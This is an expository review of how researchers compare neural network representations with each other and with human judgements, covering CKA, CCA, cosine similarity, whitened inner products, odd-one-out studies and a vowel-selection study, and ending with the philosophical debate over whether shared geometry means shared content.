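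Sometimes the design of the network limits the choice. In the attention layers of a language model, each token has a "query" and a "key", and the model uses only the inner products between queries and keys. If we double the first entry of every query and halve the first entry of every key, the output stays the same, but the angles between the keys change. Yao and colleagues conclude that such angles aren't a property of the function the model computes. They apply this to KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding keys based on their cosine similarity, and so could discard different tokens in two models with identical outputs.

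Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a single trained model are facts about that model, but they add that to generalize beyond it, one has to show that the same angles recur when the model is trained again.

The issue also affects comparisons between directions. Researchers often compare a probe's weights with a steering vector, a vector they add to activations to change a model's behaviour. Suppose both are (1, 1) in the first system, so their cosine is 1. In the second system, the steering vector becomes (3, 1), while the probe's weights must become (⅓, 1) to give the same readings. Their cosine falls to 0.60, even though both function as before.

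### Why CKA replaced CCA

Before 2019, CCA's invariance to invertible linear transformations looked like an advantage. Raghu and colleagues argued in 2017 that a similarity measure should ignore these transformations because the next layer's weights can undo them. If we multiply the activations X by an invertible matrix A and the weights W by its inverse, the next layer receives the same input: (XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW.

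Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, objected that a measure with this invariance is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are items. If the items' activations are linearly independent, an invertible matrix can turn them into any other linearly independent set, so a measure unaffected by invertible matrices must give all such representations the same score.

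We can see this by adding G to the first system as a third coordinate. The robin becomes (1, 1, 1), the penguin (1, 0, 0), the bat (0, 1, 0) and the trout (0, 0, 1). A linear probe can now separate any subset of the four animals from the rest, and CCA between this system and any other with three independent dimensions is 1.00, even if the other's coordinates are random. Every pair of animals is also √2 apart, which is the tie from the ugly duckling theorem. Once a system can express every grouping of the items, only the weights can distinguish one grouping from another.

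Kornblith and colleagues also argued that the relative scale of different directions is informative. Gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most, so stretching one direction changes what a network learns. Networks trained from different random starting weights also tend to have similar directions of greatest variation, and so similar distances between items. Kornblith and colleagues proposed CKA because it ignores rotations and overall size but not relative scale. In their experiments, CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights, while the CCA-based measures failed.

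These are good reasons to want a measure that responds to scale, but the argument about training doesn't apply to every use. If we only want to know what a trained network's next layer can read, it doesn't matter how the network would have learned from stretched inputs.

Some variants of CCA also depend on scale, though less obviously. SVCCA discards directions with little variation before applying CCA. In our second system, feathers account for 90% of the variance, so a cut-off of 90% would discard flying. Yao and colleagues point out that the CCA step can't restore the invariance lost in this earlier step.

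### Changing CKA without changing what the network does

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed how easily CKA can change when the network's behaviour hardly does. They took one set of activations, made a copy, and moved some of the items in the copy a long way in a single direction. As the distance grows, linear CKA between the original and the copy approaches:

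ρ / (1 − ρ) × (squared length of the unmoved items' mean) / (mean squared length of all items) × √PR

Here ρ is the share of items that stay in place, and PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions the items effectively use. Stretching the feather coordinate in our example fits this case because it moves the feathered animals away from the others. Half of the animals stay in place, so ρ / (1 − ρ) = 1. The two squared lengths are ¼ and ½, so their ratio is ½, and PR is 2. The limit is ½ × √2 = 0.71, compared with 0.78 when we tripled the coordinate.

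CKA can fall much further when there are many items. If the original and the copy differ only in the position of one item out of 10,000, ρ / (1 − ρ) is about 0.0001, and CKA can approach zero as that item moves away. Davari and colleagues confirmed this with a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes, although the item had to move very far. They also moved a whole class away from the others without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to nearly zero, but the same linear classifier still sorted more than 90% of both the original and the altered set correctly.

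In another experiment, they trained a network to keep its original outputs while pushing the CKA between its layers towards chosen values. Accuracy was 85.5% when they raised the similarity between all layers and 85.4% when they lowered it, compared with 85.9% for the original network. They could also make the table of CKA scores resemble a Christmas tree or a sword. In a network with raised similarities, they found that training had moved part of a single class far from the rest, much as their theorem would suggest.

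High scores can also mislead. Davari and colleagues found high CKA between the early layers of a normally trained network, one trained on random labels and an untrained one, although the layers detected visibly different patterns. They also cite a finding by Ding and colleagues that removing directions with little variation may hardly change CKA, even if a probe then performs much worse.

If we delete the flying coordinate from our second system, CKA between the full and reduced systems is 81 / (9 × √82) = 0.99, even though the reduced system can no longer distinguish the robin from the penguin. CKA was only 0.78 between two systems from which a probe could read every property, so the score can be higher when a property has disappeared than when its weight has changed.

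Davari and colleagues made most of these changes deliberately and didn't conclude that earlier studies using CKA were wrong. But the problem can arise naturally. In work they cite by Nguyen and colleagues, a few unusual images accounted for high CKA between the later layers of large networks. Davari and colleagues recommend using several measures and explaining what kind of similarity each one captures.

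### What later work found

The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that Procrustes often tracked changes in behaviour better than CKA, but no measure was best in every test. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared CKA with a more practical test, which joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another and checks how well the combination works. The two could disagree considerably. The study also notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so it is hard to say whether a value of 0.78 is high.

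A high similarity score may mean very little when there are few items and many dimensions. Suppose two systems each have p units and assign independent, normally distributed random numbers to n items. Their linear CKA is roughly p / (p + n). With 900 units, these unrelated systems score about 0.90 on 100 items and 0.08 on 10,000. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so each item has a large inner product with itself and small ones with the others. This is true in both systems, so their tables of inner products look alike.

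We can largely avoid this bias by leaving out each item's product with itself and adjusting the formula to match. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the bias in comparisons between networks and brains, where recordings often cover few items. RSA doesn't have this bias because it uses only distances between different items, but its correlations are noisy when there are few items.

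The number of items needed also depends on the version of CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models became stable with 10,000 images, whereas a version that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000. Every measure treats the list of items as fixed, but Khaous and Wisniewski found that this list can affect a comparison more than the effect under study does.

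### Cosine similarity and arbitrary scales

The problem of scale also arises within a single system. Researchers often judge how similar two words or products are by the cosine between their embeddings, the vectors a model has learned for them. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that training may not determine these cosines.

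They studied simple recommendation models, which learn a vector for each item and combine them to make a vector for each user. The predicted score is the inner product of the user's vector and the item's. If X now stands for the table of what each user has consumed, the model learns two matrices, A and B, such that XABᵀ is close to X. The rows of XA are the user vectors and the rows of B are the item vectors. One standard form of training minimises:

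‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²

The second term discourages large values, and λ controls how strongly it does so. A and B appear only in the product ABᵀ. We can therefore choose any diagonal matrix D without zeros on its diagonal, replace A with AD and replace B with BD⁻¹:

(AD)(BD⁻¹)ᵀ = ADD⁻¹Bᵀ = ABᵀ

The predictions and the training objective stay the same, so training has no reason to prefer one D to another. But the cosine between items i and j, whose vectors are bᵢ and bⱼ, becomes:

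cos(i, j) = bᵢD⁻²bⱼᵀ / (‖bᵢD⁻¹‖ ‖bⱼD⁻¹‖)

D doesn't cancel out here. Suppose a site recommends pictures of animals and has learned the item vectors (1, 1) for the robin, (1, 0) for the penguin and (0, 1) for the bat. A user with the vector (2, 1) gets predicted scores of 3, 2 and 1. If we triple the items' first coordinate and divide the user's by three, the scores are still 3, 2 and 1. But the cosines change:

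| Pair | Original cosine | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Robin and bat | 0.71 | 0.32 |

If the model has as many dimensions as items, one choice of D makes all the item vectors perpendicular. The cosine similarity between any two different items is then zero, but the recommendations stay the same.

Steck and colleagues also tested models with fewer dimensions than items. They simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. Rescaling the same trained model in different but reasonable ways gave very different similarities between items.

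The ambiguity depends on the training objective. Another common objective penalises the user vectors and the item vectors separately, using the term λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²). Stretching one set and shrinking the other then changes the penalty, so the best solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. The cosines are therefore unique, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether they match how similar the items really are.

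*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem is applying cosines to models that weren't trained to control angles. It proves that the ambiguity disappears if training requires every embedding to have length one. This is a good defence for models trained that way, but rescaling the embeddings to length one after training doesn't help, because the cosine already does that. Steck and colleagues also suggest training with cosines as one remedy. They expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

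### An inner product from the output layer

Language models have the same freedom at their output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of the computation. The model turns its input x into a final activation λ(x) and has an output vector γ(y) for each token y. The probability of y as the next token is proportional to:

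exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y))

If we multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix A and every activation by the inverse of Aᵀ, their inner products and all the probabilities stay the same. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it doesn't determine the angles between output vectors. We need some other reason to prefer one inner product over another.

Park and colleagues look for that reason in the meanings of words. They call two concepts causally separable if each can change without the other. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of male or female and English or French. They propose an inner product under which the directions for such concepts are perpendicular. To estimate it, they assume that if we pick a word at random from the vocabulary, learning that it is French tells us almost nothing about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to:

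⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much they vary in each direction and how their coordinates vary together. Dividing by it in this way is equivalent to whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions. The result no longer depends on the arbitrary matrix A, because multiplying the output vectors by A changes the covariance to A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and the extra factors cancel.

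If we treat our four animals as a whole vocabulary, whitening makes the first and second systems identical. The penguin and the bat are again equally close to the robin, because whitening gives feathers and flying equal weight. Requiring feathers and flying to be perpendicular doesn't justify equal weights, since they are perpendicular in the second system too.

Park and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their requirement leaves d numbers free in d dimensions, and they say they have no principle for choosing them, so they set them all to one for convenience. Their method removes the dependence on arbitrary coordinates but does not determine how much each concept should count.

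They tested it on LLaMA-2, an open language model, with 27 concepts defined by pairs of words. For each concept, they left out one pair at a time and checked whether the difference between its two words pointed in the same direction as the average difference for the other pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the directions matched clearly better than they did for random pairs of words. The directions for most concepts were nearly perpendicular to each other, while those for related concepts, such as pairs of languages, overlapped. Adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "king" and "King".

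The ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2, which surprised the researchers. But it did badly in Gemma, another open model, where their own inner product still worked.

### How the proposal has fared

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argue that perpendicular directions are weak evidence, because whitening produces them almost everywhere. They mainly tested a follow-up by Park's group, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, which extends the method to categories such as animals and mammals. Words for joy were nearly perpendicular to the direction for sadness, although we would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Meaningless categories made of random words such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly" showed the same pattern,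 and it appeared even when random numbers replaced the model's trained output vectors.

This happens because, if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all the token vectors perpendicular, so any invented classification of tokens would seem to fit. Real models have fewer dimensions than tokens, but random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. In d dimensions, their cosines typically differ from zero by about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026) found that whitening substantially reduced the cosines between randomly chosen embeddings in all seven models tested.

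Even the overlap between related concepts may be partly trivial. If all word vectors were perpendicular and equally long, the vector from "accept" to "accepts" would have a cosine of 0.5 with the vector from "accept" to "accepted", because both start from the same word. Shared words could therefore explain some of the overlap among verb forms, as well as why the English-to-French direction overlapped with the French-to-German direction but hardly with the German-to-Spanish one.

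The test with the omitted pairs is more convincing. If whitening had merely made all words perpendicular, an omitted pair would not be expected to line up with the average of other pairs containing different words. Golechha and colleagues therefore weaken the evidence for this particular inner product more than the evidence that some concepts have directions. A reader of *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the critique, also informally repeated the test with random tokens and found that they lay closer to the centre than the animal categories did.

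Results from other researchers are mixed. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) trained autoencoders on a model's output vectors and got meaningful features only after whitening. *Concepts Whisper* (2026), however, tested an alignment method based on whitening in 17 models with four pairs of languages and found no benefit from it (p = 0.95). *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) still uses the inner product and treats values near zero as a sign that concepts are separable, an inference that the results for random categories put in doubt.

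The method also works only for concepts that pairs of single tokens can express. Golechha and colleagues note that this excludes concepts such as truthfulness. Park and colleagues derived the method for the output layer and left intermediate layers, where most probes and sparse autoencoders operate, to future work.

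## Comparing models with people, and the choice of items and categories

To compare a network with people, we need human data in place of one of the two representations. Similarity ratings can supply this data, but people use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. Many recent studies avoid this problem by using the odd-one-out task, in which participants see three pictures and pick the one least like the other two.

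### Learning dimensions from odd-one-out choices

If someone sees a robin, a penguin and a bat and picks the bat as the odd one out, they have treated the robin and the penguin as the most similar pair. The third item provides context that can change which property counts, as in Tversky's experiments with added items. In a closely related task in *Core dimensions of human material perception*, people judged chrome similar to moonstone when the alternative was paper, but dissimilar when it was tin. The overall similarity of two items is the probability that people keep them together, averaged over all possible third items.

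The largest collection of these choices uses THINGS, a database with pictures of 1,854 objects. Those objects form 1.06 billion possible triplets, far too many to test. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that 1.46 million choices were enough to predict the others about as well as people's disagreements allow, because a few dozen dimensions account for most of the choices.

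To find these dimensions, a computer model gives each object a list of non-negative numbers, one per dimension. The similarity S of two objects is the inner product of their lists. For three objects a, b and c, the model predicts:

P(c is the odd one out) = exp(S(a, b)) / [exp(S(a, b)) + exp(S(a, c)) + exp(S(b, c))]

Suppose the dimensions are feathers and flying, and the lists are (1.5, 1) for the robin, (1.5, 0) for the penguin and (0, 1) for the bat. The similarities are 2.25 for the robin and the penguin, 1 for the robin and the bat, and 0 for the penguin and the bat. The model predicts that people will pick the bat 72% of the time and the penguin 21%. Training adjusts the numbers in the lists to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, while pushing most of those numbers towards zero.

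The choices alone don't determine the dimensions, because rotating all the lists together leaves every inner product, and therefore every prediction, the same. Requiring the numbers to be non-negative and mostly zero rules out most rotations and tends to produce dimensions that people can name, such as "colourful" or "animal-related".

The first 1.46 million choices gave 49 dimensions. A later set of about 4.7 million gave 66, even though the original 49 already predicted choices about as well as possible. So 49 isn't the number of properties people use.

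Some evidence suggests that the dimensions mean something to people. *Revealing Key Dimensions Underlying the Recognition of Dynamic Human Actions* derived 28 dimensions from judgements of videos and asked 21 new participants to rate 20 of the videos on each dimension. Similarities calculated from these ratings correlated at 0.78 with those from the learned dimensions. People can therefore recognise the dimensions, although they may not rely on them when they choose.

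The standard task doesn't specify in what respect participants should compare the objects. Researchers can specify this to ask a narrower question. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged the same 190 objects by their appearance, their function or where one would expect to find them.

### Predicting similarity for new pictures

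Human judgements are expensive to collect, so researchers have tried to predict them from network activations. One method uses linear regression to predict each of the 49 dimensions from a vision network's activations for the 1,854 pictures. It then calculates similarities from the predicted dimensions, including for pictures that no participant has judged.

In tests with 53 networks, this worked very well for varied pictures. The average of the eight best networks correlated with human similarities at 0.861 for 48 new pictures of familiar kinds of object, and at 0.898 for 48 objects of kinds missing from the training set. It also did well, with correlations of up to 0.843, on three older sets of pictures for which people had rated or arranged the items instead of picking the odd one out.

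It failed on sets of 120 pictures from a single category (animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables), where the highest correlation was only 0.541. This is probably because three objects drawn at random from 1,854 rarely belong to the same category, so the choices contain little information about how one animal differs from another. A dimension such as "animal-related" separates a robin from a teapot but doesn't show whether the robin is more like a penguin or a bat. Regression has successfully predicted finer dimensions derived from judgements within one category, objects people handle, so the networks themselves may not be the cause.

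### Which dimensions people share with a vision network

A correlation between two sets of similarities doesn't show which properties produced it. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) addressed this by giving a network the same task as people. The network, VGG-16, had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. For each set of three pictures, they found the two whose activations in the network's second-to-last layer had the largest inner product, and counted the third as the odd one out. They then learned one set of dimensions from 20 million of these choices and another from 4.7 million human choices.

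The network's set had 70 dimensions and the human set had 68. The overall similarities had a correlation of 0.55. Some pairs of dimensions matched much better, with correlations of up to 0.80, but the correlations declined steadily after the best few pairs.

Two raters who didn't know which dimensions came from people classified each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. Most human dimensions were semantic, such as animals or food. The network had many more visual dimensions, such as roundness, and more mixed ones, such as green and organic. The raters agreed on 82% of these classifications. They worked in the researchers' own laboratory, but a separate check using text embeddings found the same pattern. CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures, also had a bias towards visual properties, but a weaker one.

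Even dimensions with similar names could differ. The animal dimension in the human data was high for animals in general, but its closest match in the network was very low for some animals and high for cages and mesh. Mahner and colleagues had examined the network's dimensions with heatmaps and with artificial images designed to maximise them, and both seemed to confirm the labels. They found the mismatch only when they looked for pictures on which the two dimensions disagreed.

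The network and people also often made the same choice for different reasons, which the researchers identified by removing one dimension at a time and measuring how much the predicted choice changed. Agreement on the odd one out is therefore weak evidence that a network compares things in the same respects as people do.

### Coarse and fine comparisons

The kind of triplet also affects how closely a network seems to match people. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) collected choices from 473 people on three kinds of triplet. Coarse triplets had pictures from three different categories, fine triplets had three pictures from one category, and boundary triplets had two from one category and one from another. Five people saw each triplet.

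The table shows how often networks agreed with the majority choice. Random guessing would give 33%. The figures for people show how often one participant agreed with the majority of the others.

| Triplets | People | Networks before further training | Networks after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.9% | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% |
| Fine | 65.9% | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% |
| Boundary | 89.2% | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% |

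Before the further training, the image classifiers matched people almost perfectly on boundary triplets, but one of them did hardly better than guessing on coarse triplets. A researcher who tested only boundary triplets would have missed this failure. Boundary triplets resemble the classifiers' original task of telling categories apart. Training on that task did little to make them place a lizard closer to a dog than to a plant with the same texture.

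Muttenthaler and colleagues first adjusted a network to fit the THINGS choices. For the further training, they used it to label ten million new triplets and trained the other networks on those labels. Coarse agreement rose above the human figure, which is possible because a network that always gave the majority answer would score 100%. The training also moved pictures of lizards closer to those of other animals and improved classification from a single example in 32 of 40 tests.

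The researchers point out that their networks don't account for how context affects similarity, and that judgements may vary between people and cultures. They also doubt that a perfect match with human judgements is always desirable, because those judgements contain mistakes and contradictions.

### Categories and typicality in language models

Language models show a similar split between broad categories and finer structure. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 models with the results of psychology experiments from the 1970s. Those experiments covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, and people rated how typical each item was of its category.

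To test the categories, Shani and colleagues grouped each model's word embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. They compared the two groupings with a score that is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Every model did better than chance, and scores at each model's best layer averaged about 0.55. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times larger.

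If a model represents typicality as people do, "robin" should be closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. The researchers measured this closeness by cosine similarity and correlated it with the human typicality ratings. Most correlations were below 0.2, and the best were about 0.4. Layers that separated the categories best tended to capture typicality worse.

The models may still represent typicality despite these low correlations. The main results come from the input layer, where a word's embedding doesn't yet depend on its context, and cosines can change with rescaling that doesn't affect a model's output. But Bolik and colleagues also found almost no relationship with typicality when they compared sets of active latents, so the failure isn't specific to cosines.

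Shani and colleagues attribute the difference to language models compressing information more aggressively than people do. As evidence, they show that the models' clusters score better than human categories on a measure that favours simple groupings whose members lie close together. But the clustering method chooses groups whose members lie close together, which gives the models an advantage from the start, so the result is poor evidence about how people and models differ.

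### Reweighting a model before comparing it

A network might represent the right properties but give them the wrong weights. Many researchers therefore learn new weights from human judgements before comparing the network with people. The simplest method multiplies each feature by its own weight. A more flexible method applies a full linear transformation, which can also mix features.

Reweighting usually improves the fit, but it can hide the differences that the comparison was meant to detect. The two systems in the previous section differed only in the size of the feather coordinate. If people's judgements match the second system, reweighting lets the first match them equally well, so no amount of data could then show which system was originally more like people.

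Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, measured how often this kind of confusion occurs. They took 20 vision models and fitted a full linear transformation for each one to 4.5 million human choices from THINGS. They then treated each fitted model in turn as if it were the human population:

1. The model produced artificial odd-one-out choices, with enough randomness to match the disagreement among real people.
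2. All 20 models, including the one that had produced the choices, started again from their original activations and learned new transformations from part of the artificial data.
3. The researchers tested which model best predicted the choices for pictures it hadn't been fitted to.

If the method worked perfectly, the model that had produced the choices would always win. It won less than 20% of the time with a few thousand triplets, less than half the time with 100,000, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would be right 5% of the time, so the method isn't useless, but almost no experiment collects 4.2 million triplets.

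The mistakes were systematic, and one version of CLIP was often picked when another model had produced the data. Models were harder to identify if the transformation had changed their geometry a lot or if their transformed activations used many dimensions. Giving every model the same number of adjustable weights didn't help. In a larger set of 30 models, the picked model had the same type of training (on labels, on images alone, or on images with text) as the model that produced the data only 73.7% of the time.

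Avitan and Golan found that restricting the transformation made the right model easier to identify but all the models worse at predicting human choices. They suggest using pictures on which the models disagree, or limiting the weights in ways that have some independent justification. Their percentages apply to this task and this set of models. They add that real studies face a harder problem, because the process that produces human judgements isn't among the candidates.

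### Keeping only some of the features

Pruning is a stricter alternative that keeps some features unchanged and discards the rest, in effect setting every weight to one or zero. Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson (2025), in *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models*, pruned a layer of 4,096 features in VGG-19, a network similar to VGG-16. For each of several categories, with 120 pictures each, they kept the features that best predicted human ratings of similarity within the category. The table gives the share of the variation in ratings that the network explained.

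| Category | All features | After pruning | Features kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 34% | 60% | 869 |
| Transport | 29% | 48% | 743 |
| Fruit | 8% | 19% | 626 |
| Furniture | 7% | 19% | 703 |
| Vegetables | 10% | 22% | 543 |

These figures come from the same ratings that guided the pruning, so they overstate the benefit. The researchers relied on their earlier work to show that pruning also improves predictions for new pictures.

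Only one feature survived pruning in all five categories, and about 1,500 survived in none. Bavaresco and colleagues take this as evidence against a core set of features that matter for every category. But five random selections of the same sizes would, on average, share less than one feature and leave about 1,600 unused. The small overlap could therefore also arise if many features were interchangeable and pruning kept an almost arbitrary subset of them.

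Two other results suggest that the selections aren't arbitrary. The fruit and vegetable selections overlapped about twice as much as random ones would. The researchers also used each selection to describe 50,000 unrelated pictures and, for each one, found the direction in which the pictures varied most. The pictures' positions along these directions correlated at 0.90 between the fruit and vegetable selections, but only 0.14 between fruit and transport. Random selections from one layer would probably correlate much more strongly than 0.14.

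People may well compare fruit and vehicles in different respects, as Gärdenfors's variable weights allow. But a network that needs a different set of features for each category doesn't contain the rule for choosing them. That choice comes from the human ratings. A good fit after pruning therefore shows that the network has suitable features, but not that it compares things as people do.

### Which vowels to compare

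All these studies required choosing which items to include, and most comparisons offer no independent way to check whether that choice led to the right answer. Khaous and Wisniewski found an exception in speech. A vowel's sound depends largely on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, called formants, which roughly track the height of the tongue and how far back it is. Standard signal processing can measure formants from a recording, so the distance between two vowels is known independently of any neural network's representations.

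They studied recordings in 15 languages, from Spanish with five vowel categories to English with 28. For each system, they averaged its activations over all examples of a vowel and used RSA to compare the results with the measured formants. They did this for 27 representations:

| Type of representation | Number | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained speech and audio models | 8 | 0.90 |
| Standard acoustic features, with no learning | 3 | 0.85 |
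| Neural audio compressors | 4 | 0.84 |
| Four formants used directly | 1 | 0.76 |
| Untrained networks | 9 | 0.50 |
| An image model applied to pictures of the sound | 2 | 0.33 |

A typical research question would be whether a trained speech model captures the arrangement of vowels better than the standard acoustic features do. To see how far the answer depends on the condition set, the items and categories being compared, Khaous and Wisniewski repeatedly drew random sets of English vowels. They calculated the gap between one trained model and one set of acoustic features each time:

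| Vowels compared | Average gap | Standard deviation across selections |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.055 | 0.144 |
| 7 | 0.054 | 0.082 |
| 12 | 0.059 | 0.047 |
| 20 | 0.058 | 0.023 |
| All 28 | 0.059 | – |

With five vowels, the average gap was 0.0545, but two researchers who chose different sets would get gaps that differed by 0.146 on average. Some would probably find the acoustic features ahead. The number of vowels hardly affected the average gap, but the spread was much smaller with 20 vowels, which made an unusual result less likely. The smaller spread is partly unavoidable, because any two sets of 20 from 28 share at least 12 vowels.

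Random sets may include some that no phonetician would choose. When the researchers kept only sets whose vowels were about as spread out as those of real languages, the standard deviation for five vowels fell from 0.144 to 0.113, still twice the average gap. Four summary measures of how well a set covered the range of vowels explained only about 10% of the variation between sets. A paper therefore needs to list the categories it used, because readers can't judge their effect from a general description.

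### Merging categories and discarding recordings

Researchers also decide how finely to divide the categories. Phoneticians disagree, for example, about whether a long and a short vowel should count as one category or two. Merging the 28 English categories into 12 raised scores by 0.077 on average, but by 0.123 for the six weakest representations and only 0.028 for the six strongest. It also reduced a strong speech model's lead over its untrained versions from 0.317 to 0.224.

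Another common step is to discard very short vowels, whose formants are hard to measure. In Polish, the only language where the acoustic features beat the trained model, raising the minimum length from zero to 100 milliseconds reduced their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that they could identify the most affected languages by checking which vowels the rule removed, but they could not. Russian lost the most vowels but showed only the fourth-largest effect, and across the 15 languages vowel loss was almost unrelated to the size of the effect.

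Reporting only a model's best layer can also favour deep models. A model with 25 layers has 25 chances to score well, whereas a set of acoustic features has only one. The researchers estimated that this advantage accounted for 46% of the trained models' reported lead. They found the same problem with images of simple shapes. When they compared layers at the same relative depth instead of picking the best, raw pixels beat all three trained vision models.

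To compare these choices, they used a common scale on which 0% is the score of a typical untrained network and 100% is a perfect match with the formants. The trained models' lead over the acoustic features is 9.4% of this scale. Each choice could shift the lead by the following amount:

| Choice | Shift |
|---|---|
| Which 14 English vowels to include | 10.7% |
| Minimum vowel length | 8.6% |
| 28 categories or 12 | 8.3% |
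| How to measure distance | 7.2% |
| Best layer or a fixed depth | 4.9% |
| Number of dimensions kept for Procrustes | 4.2% |
| Mean or median of the examples | 0.8% |

The table only partly supports the claim in the paper's title that what researchers compare matters more than how they compare it. The choice of vowels is the only effect clearly distinguishable from the others, and its margin of error comes from repeated selections within English, while most of the other margins come from differences between languages. The remaining estimates, including those for choices about how to measure similarity, are too uncertain to rank.

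### Which rankings survive

Many papers report only which model came first, and this turned out to be more stable than the size of the gap. The table shows the correlation between rankings from two different selections of English vowels:

| Vowels in each selection | All 27 representations | 16 without the untrained networks and the image model |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 14 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
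| 5 | 0.54 | 0.31 |

The second column is the better guide to practice, because it is easy to rank a trained speech model above an untrained one. Rankings in that column were still fairly stable with 14 vowels. For comparison, the RSA and Procrustes rankings of the same 16 representations had a correlation of 0.64 in English. With five vowels, there are only ten distances to rank, so the scores can take few values and some models tie. This case is realistic, because Spanish has only five vowels.

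Rankings of languages by the size of a trained model's lead over acoustic features were much less stable. Changing either the minimum vowel length or the distance measure produced rankings that correlated at only about 0.5 with the original. With just 15 languages, these estimates are imprecise, but they give little support to claims that a speech model represents one language better than another.

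Khaous and Wisniewski set several limits on their conclusions. The results on selecting and merging vowels come from English alone, because no other language in the sample had enough categories. They tested the effect of minimum length on only eight representations. The choice of layer is the only one they checked outside speech. Studies that treat each input separately don't have to make decisions about grouping, but they still have to decide which inputs to include. The formants are measurements and could contain a consistent error that repeated measurement wouldn't reveal.

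Goodman's argument was about which properties people count, but in this study the property is fixed in advance, and vowels are alike if their two lowest formants are close. The results still depend partly on which vowels someone includes, but this dependence can be measured and doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Two researchers with different sets of 20 vowels would rank the models almost identically, while two with different sets of five often wouldn't.

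Most human concepts have no equivalent of the formants. For BIRD, we could draw many sets of animals and measure how much a model's score changes from set to set. But if two sets led to opposite results, we would need some other reason to trust one of them.

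## Whether the same geometry means the same content

The researchers in the vowel study knew which property the distances should reflect, but this is usually unknown for a layer inside a network. If two systems place the same items at the same relative distances, they may represent the same property, or different properties that happen to vary together across those items. Philosophers debated this problem in the 1990s, before RSA was named, and their debate influenced its development.

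### Concepts as positions in activation space

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a network's activation space, and that concepts with nearby positions have similar meanings. *Representation in Neural Networks* (Townsend, 2023) describes an early version in which each axis stands for one property. In a colour network, for example, each axis might stand for a range of wavelengths, and a colour's position would give the amount of light in each range.

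In *Holism* (1992), Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that we can compare two people's concepts by their positions in a space only if both people have the same space, which requires the dimensions to have the same meanings. Philosophers had struggled to say when two meanings are the same, and similarity of meaning was supposed to avoid that problem. On this objection, the problem returns for the dimensions.

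### Laakso and Cottrell's experiments

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that the dimensions don't need to match. They proposed that two points in different spaces represent the same thing if each has the same distances to the other points in its own space. To measure this, they used the method now called RSA.

They tried this on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data were readings of each sample's light across the visible spectrum. The networks received the samples in four encodings, which Laakso and Cottrell compared to species with different senses:

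| Encoding | What the network received for each sample |
|---|---|
| Real | 12 readings, scaled to between 0 and 1 |
| Binary | the same readings as 96 zeros and ones |
| Gaussian | each reading spread over five units, with those nearest its value most active |
| Sequential | only the sample's number in the list, from 001 to 627, with one unit per digit |

The sequential encoding carried information about colour only because the list was in colour order.

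For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units and compared the activations of those units. The correlations between networks trained on the same encoding were all above 0.87. Correlations between the real, binary and Gaussian encodings were all above 0.8, and those with the sequential encoding were somewhat lower.

A second experiment used the real and sequential encodings and varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Among those with three to ten, the average correlation within each encoding was 0.934. This is good evidence that spaces with different numbers of dimensions can be compared.

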